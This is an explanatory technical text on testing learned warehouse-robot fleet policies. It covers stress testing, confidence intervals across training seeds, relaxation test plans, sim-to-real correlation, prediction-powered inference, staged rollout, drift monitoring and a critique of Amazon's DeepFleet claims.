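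The search can also miss failures, so finding none is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that a program rewarded for likely events may learn to choose only them and never reach a failure. Designers often add a hint, such as a reward for bringing a car closer to a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems where rewards give little guidance, and found failures without the hint in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

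### Seeds and intervals

Test results vary between episodes and between training runs. Suppose the pick rate has a standard deviation of 30 lines between episodes with the same policy and 40 between policies from different training runs. For eight policies with 50 episodes each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{40^2}{8} + \frac{30^2}{400}} \approx 14$$

Treating the 400 episodes as independent would give only 2.5. Running ten times as many episodes would leave the true figure at about 14, but training eight more policies would reduce it to 10.

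Version 1 may have treated episodes from the same training run as independent when calculating the confidence interval for HSNAC's pick rate. It reports 139.98 ± 0.19 lines per picker (95% confidence interval, eight seeds). For that interval to reflect differences between training runs, the eight separately trained policies would need almost identical pick rates. The width fits a calculation that treats about 400 episodes as independent.

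In *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, the researchers ran each design method ten times and tested each resulting controller ten times in the original simulator and ten times in a pseudo-reality.

Giving every controller the same orders and breakdowns makes comparisons more precise. If two controllers' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 across episodes, a paired comparison needs only a fifth as many episodes as an unpaired one. Each kind of event needs its own sequence of random numbers, or one extra draw for a handling time could change every later breakdown.

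Testing many switches also increases the risk of a false alarm. If no switch has any effect, seven independent tests at the 5% level still have a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The tester should therefore decide beforehand which comparison determines whether the policy passes.

### A test plan for the Dematic simulator

The plan below covers the six listed assumptions and the five-second decision step. The relaxed values are examples, which a site should replace with its own measurements.

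| Assumption | Relaxed setting | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| One-third scale | Full-length trips | Walking distance, length of episode |
| Instant loading | Handling time varies, averaging 10 seconds per line | AGVs waiting at shelves |
| Pass-through | Workers queue where they cannot pass | Deadlocks, waiting in aisles |
| Fixed team | One picker leaves and one AGV stops partway through | AGVs waiting for absent pickers |
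| Commitment | Pickers abandon one trip in 20 | Wasted trips by AGVs |
| First in, first out | One order in ten jumps the queue | Delays to other orders |
| Five-second step | One-second step | Pickers heading for the same AGV |

Seven switches have 128 combinations, but a fractional design still needs only 16. The tester varies the first four assumptions in every possible way and sets the others as follows:

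- Commitment is off when an odd number of scale, loading and pass-through are off.
- The five-second step is off when an odd number of loading, pass-through and the fixed team are off.
- First in, first out is off when an odd number of scale, pass-through and the fixed team are off.

One of the 16 runs is the original simulator, one has all seven assumptions off, and the rest have three or four off. This arrangement also separates three likely interactions from each other: scale with loading, pass-through with the fixed team (a stopped AGV blocks an aisle only if both are off), and pass-through with the decision step (collision checks every five seconds would miss most encounters). Each of the three is still mixed with the interactions between two other pairs of assumptions. Seven more runs, each with a single assumption off, help to separate them and bring the total to 23 settings.

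Testing eight trained policies and the two heuristics for 50 episodes in each setting requires 11,500 episodes, which would take about three and a half days at version 1's simulation speed. This estimate accounts for longer trips and shorter steps, but not for the extra time that handling and queues add to each episode.

Retraining with full-length trips and one-second steps would require 15 times as many simulation steps, so a single run would take about seven and a half days instead of 12 hours. Eight runs one after another would take 60 days, so it makes sense to test the frozen policies first and retrain only if the results justify it.

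The decision should rest on how the learned policies compare with Follow Me when all seven assumptions are off. If they stay clearly ahead and cause no more deadlocks than Follow Me, the next step is to search for rarer failures. If they fall behind, the 16 runs indicate which assumptions matter most, and a sweep of each can show whether the site is close to the point where the policies start to fail. Retraining with those assumptions off would then show how much of the loss comes from having trained with them on.

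### Assumptions that nobody listed

A relaxation test covers only the assumptions that someone thought to list. Version 1 of the paper is unusually open about its simplifications, but its list still leaves some out. The five-second step, for example, appears instead in a passage about computing speed. The orders draw on randomly distributed locations, so the tests apparently had no area of especially popular items. The simulator also registers each pick automatically, whereas in the planned real system a picker confirms it by voice or by scanning a barcode. If a picker forgot to scan an item, the software might send someone else to collect it.

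Stress testing has the same limit, because the search can combine only events that the simulator can represent. Pickers and supervisors would probably find some omissions if they reviewed the list. The tester could also run the policy in a simulator that another team built independently, which may include something the first team overlooked.

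## Checking simulation against physical robots and working sites

A physical trial includes every condition in the building, whether or not anyone thought to list it. If pickers forget to scan items or two AGVs cannot pass in a doorway, the measured pick rate reflects it. But physical trials are slow and cover few situations, so one of their best uses is to check how far to trust a simulator that can cover many more.

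### Wrong scores and right rankings

An operator deciding how many pickers to hire needs an accurate pick rate. An operator choosing between controllers needs only the right ranking. The performance gap measures accuracy for a single policy. For rankings, Aljalbout and colleagues describe the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which Kadian and colleagues introduced in their navigation study:

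$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is policy $i$'s score in simulation, $y_i$ is its score in reality, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all policies. The table gives invented pick rates for four controllers.

| Controller | Real warehouse | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 610 | 1,000 | 540 |
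| B | 580 | 940 | 530 |
| C | 540 | 860 | 580 |
| D | 510 | 800 | 590 |
| Correlation with real rates | | 1.00 | −0.90 |

Simulator 1 overstates every rate by 57–64% but ranks the controllers correctly. Simulator 2 gets the average right and is never off by more than 80 lines, but an operator who relied on it would choose D, the worst controller.

A single very bad policy can make the correlation misleading. Adding an untrained policy that completes 50 lines an hour both in reality and in simulator 2 would raise that simulator's correlation from −0.90 to 0.96, although the simulator would still rank D first. The test should therefore use policies that the operator would seriously consider. It should also use many of them, because with nine policies, the number Kadian and colleagues had, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96.

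### Shared robots for testing teams

Few research groups own a fleet of robots, but they can run code remotely on up to 20 small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a free public testbed. MARBLER (2023) connected the Robotarium to standard MARL software, but training was slow. *JaxRobotarium* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the simulator for graphics processors and made training up to 20 times faster.

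In the experiments, a policy selects a nearby point for each robot to drive to, and a controller converts this into a speed and turning rate. Another program adjusts these commands to prevent collisions. The new simulator reproduced the older one's robot paths exactly, but this doesn't show that either simulator matches the physical robots.

Jain and colleagues trained policies with four MARL algorithms on eight tasks. They ran the best policy for each combination of algorithm and task five times on the physical robots, making 160 runs in total. The table gives average results for four tasks, with the simulated result before each arrow and the physical one after it. The last column gives the correlation between the four simulated averages and the four physical ones.

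| Task | PQN | QMIX | MAPPO | IPPO | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material transport: material left (lower is better) | 68.3 → 66.3 | 10.9 → 5.5 | 37.2 → 35.7 | 26.7 → 12.4 | 0.98 |
| Warehouse: deliveries | 1.2 → 1.6 | 2.2 → 1.8 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Continuous version of RWARE: shelves delivered | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 6.2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.55 |
| Predator-prey: times the robots tag the prey | 4.4 → 1.4 | 0.4 → 3.6 | 1.4 → 0.6 | 5.2 → 3.8 | 0.13 |

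With only four algorithms, each correlation is very uncertain. Still, the large differences came in tasks where small errors can grow. In predator-prey, the robots chase a more agile robot that reacts to them, so a small change in one robot's position can send the prey in a different direction. In the tasks from MARBLER, including the first two in the table, robots mostly interact with things that do not move. Jain and colleagues conclude that simulating single robots accurately does not guarantee that a team will be simulated accurately. Warehouses involve both kinds of interaction, since shelves stay still but pickers and AGVs react to one another.

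The robots never collided in the physical runs, but there were still large differences in performance. The collision-avoidance software may have contributed to these differences, because the testbed cannot run the simulator's version of the calculation, and the version it runs instead sometimes gives a different answer to the same problem. A warehouse has a similar risk if its traffic software differs from the simulator's.

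In predator-prey, PQN beat QMIX in simulation but lost to it on the robots. This reversal is uncertain, because QMIX led by 2.2 tags on the robots with a standard error of about 1.7. The reversal appeared again in a second experiment with 15 runs per policy, but QMIX led by only 1.0 tag on the robots. When the researchers retrained both policies with random noise in the robots' actions, PQN won both in simulation and on the robots.

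Jain and colleagues report that the noise reduced the gap between simulation and reality for both algorithms. For PQN, the gap shrank only as a share of the simulated score. Without noise, PQN scored 3.0 tags in simulation and 1.6 on physical robots, compared with 6.7 and 4.7 with noise. The gap therefore grew from 1.4 to 2.0 tags but fell from 47% to 30% of the simulated score. The policy with noise is still clearly the better one to use, because its physical score was almost three times as high.

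Testbeds like this can reveal errors in how a simulator models robots' movement and their effects on each other. They have no human pickers, who take breaks and need time to lift items, so finding most omissions from a warehouse's task model requires a test at a working site.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real trials alone often leave a wide range of uncertainty, and simulation alone can be badly biased. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine them. They run $n$ cases both in reality and in simulation, and another $k$ cases only in simulation. The estimate of average real performance is

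$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where $F_i$ is the real result of case $i$, $G_i$ is its simulated result, and $G'_j$ is the result of an additional simulated case. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the simulation influences the estimate. With $\beta = 1$, the formula takes the average of the additional simulations and corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated results. This is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions.

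Suppose a policy averages 610 lines an hour over 25 real shifts. A simulator given the same orders and staff averages 1,000. Another 500 simulated shifts, representing the site's usual range of conditions, average 980, so the 25 real shifts were probably a little easier than usual. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate of the policy's real average under usual conditions is $610 - 1{,}000 + 980 = 590$ lines an hour.

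The best value of $\beta$ depends on how closely the results match from shift to shift. If $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results, and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_G$ are their standard deviations, then

$$\beta = \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho\,\frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Suppose the real rates have a standard deviation of 40 and the simulated ones 60, with a correlation of 0.9. The best $\beta$ is then 0.57.

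| Method | Estimated pick rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 real shifts only | 610 | 8.0 |
| Combined, $\beta = 1$ | 590 | 6.5 |
| Combined, $\beta = 0.57$ | 599 | 3.8 |

Matching the last row without simulation would take about 109 real shifts. Simulating more shifts would add little, because even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only to 3.5. If the correlation were 0.2, the best $\beta$ would give a standard error of 7.8, hardly better than the real shifts alone, and $\beta = 1$ would give a much worse 13.3.

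This correlation compares shifts under one policy, whereas the sim-to-real coefficient compares policies. A simulator may rank policies well without predicting which shifts will go badly, and it would then be of little use here.

Results with real machines vary just as widely. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real measurements of the distance from a self-driving car to the nearest vehicle at intersections. Their 138 paired cases and 781 additional simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real cases would have. The correlation was only 0.07 for a four-legged robot's speed errors, and adding simulations barely improved the estimate.

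The researchers then used 50 of the robot's 200 paired tests to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but left fewer tests for the estimate. The best version reduced the variance by 6%. Luo and colleagues write that the same reduction would otherwise have needed 38% more real tests. But variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6% more would have been enough.

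Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. They tested 60 objects in both reality and simulation, and 700 more in simulation only. For a policy whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, adding the simulated results reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width took over 25% fewer real trials than it would have with real trials alone. The method did not reduce the number of real trials needed for another policy, where the correlation was about −0.05.

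Their method, SureSim, also gives a stronger guarantee. Its intervals contain the true average at least as often as stated, however few trials there are, provided scores have known limits and the test cases are a random sample. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the data, which can make the interval too narrow when there are few real trials. Badithela and colleagues tested this by treating one simulator as reality, and found that Luo and colleagues' intervals could become less reliable as simulations were added.

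A warehouse would have trouble providing the required random sample. Managers may choose quiet shifts for the trial, and a backlog or outbreak of illness can affect several shifts in a row. Both methods also estimate only an average, so a policy with a good estimated average could still stop all work in the building once a month.

### Introducing a policy in stages

An operator can begin by replaying a day's logged orders, staffing and breakdowns in the simulator under the site's current rules, because the correct result is already known. If the warehouse completed 600 order lines an hour that day and the simulator gives 900, something is missing from the simulator.

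Aljalbout and colleagues describe a more detailed check called *offline replay error*. It feeds a robot's recorded actions into the simulator and averages the squared difference between simulated and real states:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

In a warehouse, the recorded actions would be the workers' destinations, and the most useful comparison would probably be between their simulated and actual arrival times. The check covers only situations that arose under the old rules.

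When the operator simulates the new policy, the simulated pickers should not repeat their recorded movements, because they would still go where the old rules sent them. Luo and colleagues compared driving simulations in which other road users followed fixed paths with simulations in which those road users reacted. For one measure of near-collisions at intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of simulation was only about 0.43.

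The next stage, often called *shadow mode*, is to run the policy on live data without acting on its output. This can reveal missing location data, slow responses and instructions a supervisor would recognise as absurd. But it cannot show what would have happened if workers had followed the policy. For example, if the policy assigns six pickers to one aisle, the queue this would cause never forms, and the next observation comes from a warehouse still run under the old rules.

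A trial in a limited zone shows the consequences of the policy's decisions. To make the comparison fair, the operator can choose at random each day whether the policy or the existing rule controls the zone. If the pick rate typically varies by 6% from day to day, an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 23 days under each controller. The operator should clear any backlog before changing controllers, or delays caused by one will affect the other's results.

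A small trial in one zone may not reproduce the congestion of a whole building. The Dematic and Edinburgh policies would also need a network resized for the zone's smaller team.

If the results are good, the operator can extend the policy to more zones and keep a hand-written rule as a fallback. The software might switch to that rule when location data stops arriving, when a deadlock lasts more than two minutes, or when waiting times pass a preset limit. The handover needs its own test. If the fallback is Pick, Don't Move, for example, pickers may be far from their zones when the software switches, and AGVs will be carrying half-finished orders.

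Amazon is taking some of these steps with a new version of its Proteus robot, which moves carts and accepts instructions in ordinary language. According to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, the company is piloting it in its laboratories and plans to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

### Monitoring for drift

A policy that passes every stage can become unsuitable as products, staff and the layout change. Liu and David note that the information in a simulator can go out of date, and that a *digital twin* can address this. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system that stays connected to it, so engineers can update the simulator with new observations or the results of deliberate experiments.

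The difference between predicted and actual trip times is a useful early warning because it can grow before the pick rate falls. Suppose the simulator predicts an average of 30 seconds, and the real daily average varies around this with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. An alarm that sounds when one day's average exceeds 34.5 seconds would catch a sudden problem. But if trips became permanently slower by 1.5 seconds, the alarm would take about 44 working days on average to sound.

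A *cumulative sum* detects small, lasting changes sooner. If $x_t$ is the average trip time on day $t$, the software calculates

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 30.75\right)$$

and sounds an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 6. Ordinary days tend to bring the sum back towards zero, while the slower trips add an average of 0.75 a day, so the alarm sounds after about eight days. The price is more false alarms, roughly one a year instead of one every two or three years.

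An alarm is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to retrain. A supervisor may be able to deal with a blocked aisle, and new staff may soon get faster. If the change lasts, the operator can recalibrate the simulator and use it to compare the existing policy with the hand-written rule and a retrained policy. Retraining is worthwhile if the new policy does clearly better there. The new policy should then go through replay and shadow mode before it directs anyone.

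Continuing to use the hand-written rule on a few randomly chosen days also provides a useful control, as in a relaxation test. If the pick rate falls only under the learned policy, that policy probably no longer suits the building.

### What Amazon has published

In the best-known recent claim about learned fleet control, Amazon announced in 2025 that DeepFleet would coordinate its warehouse robots and improve their travel time by 10%. The announcement gives no baseline, number of sites or test period. It also refers to a 10% improvement in "travel efficiency", which differs slightly because covering 10% more distance in the same time reduces the time per trip by only about 9%. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) repeats the 10% as a reduction that the company says it has achieved.

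The technical paper, *DeepFleet*, evaluates a different ability. Amazon's researchers tested how well four models could predict robot movements over the next 60 seconds, using seven days of records from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of training. One of their measures was the share of travel time that robots lose to congestion:

$$\frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free}}}{t_{\text{total}}}$$

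Here $t_{\text{total}}$ is the robots' travel time and $t_{\text{free}}$ is what it would have been if they could pass through each other. The measure is therefore the share of travel time that the pass-through assumption would leave out. The most accurate model's estimate was off by 3.4%, while that of the least accurate, which treats the floor as an image, was off by 187%.

A model that predicts congestion this well could help test other controllers. But accurate predictions alone do not show that DeepFleet shortens trips, and nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a measurement of the 10% reduction.

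Independent evidence about Amazon's warehouses mostly concerns injuries. Infobae cites a US Senate inquiry that found 30% more accidents than the industry average in 2023. It also cites 2021 and 2022 reports by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, that found higher accident rates at Amazon sites with robots than at those without. Engadget cites the coalition's finding that Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers in 2024 but accounted for 56% of serious injuries. The study that found fewer severe injuries but more minor ones at robotic sites used data from 2016 to 2019, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. All these figures predate the DeepFleet announcement, and none separates the effect of fleet control from that of the robots themselves or the pace of work.

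Announcements are also weak evidence that a system will stay in use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinates several robotic arms. According to an update to the page four months later, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though the underlying technology will continue to support employees.

Amazon is in an unusually good position to provide better evidence because it has robots at more than 300 facilities. It could first introduce a new version of DeepFleet at randomly chosen sites, then compare travel times, completed orders and injuries there with those at the remaining sites over the same months.
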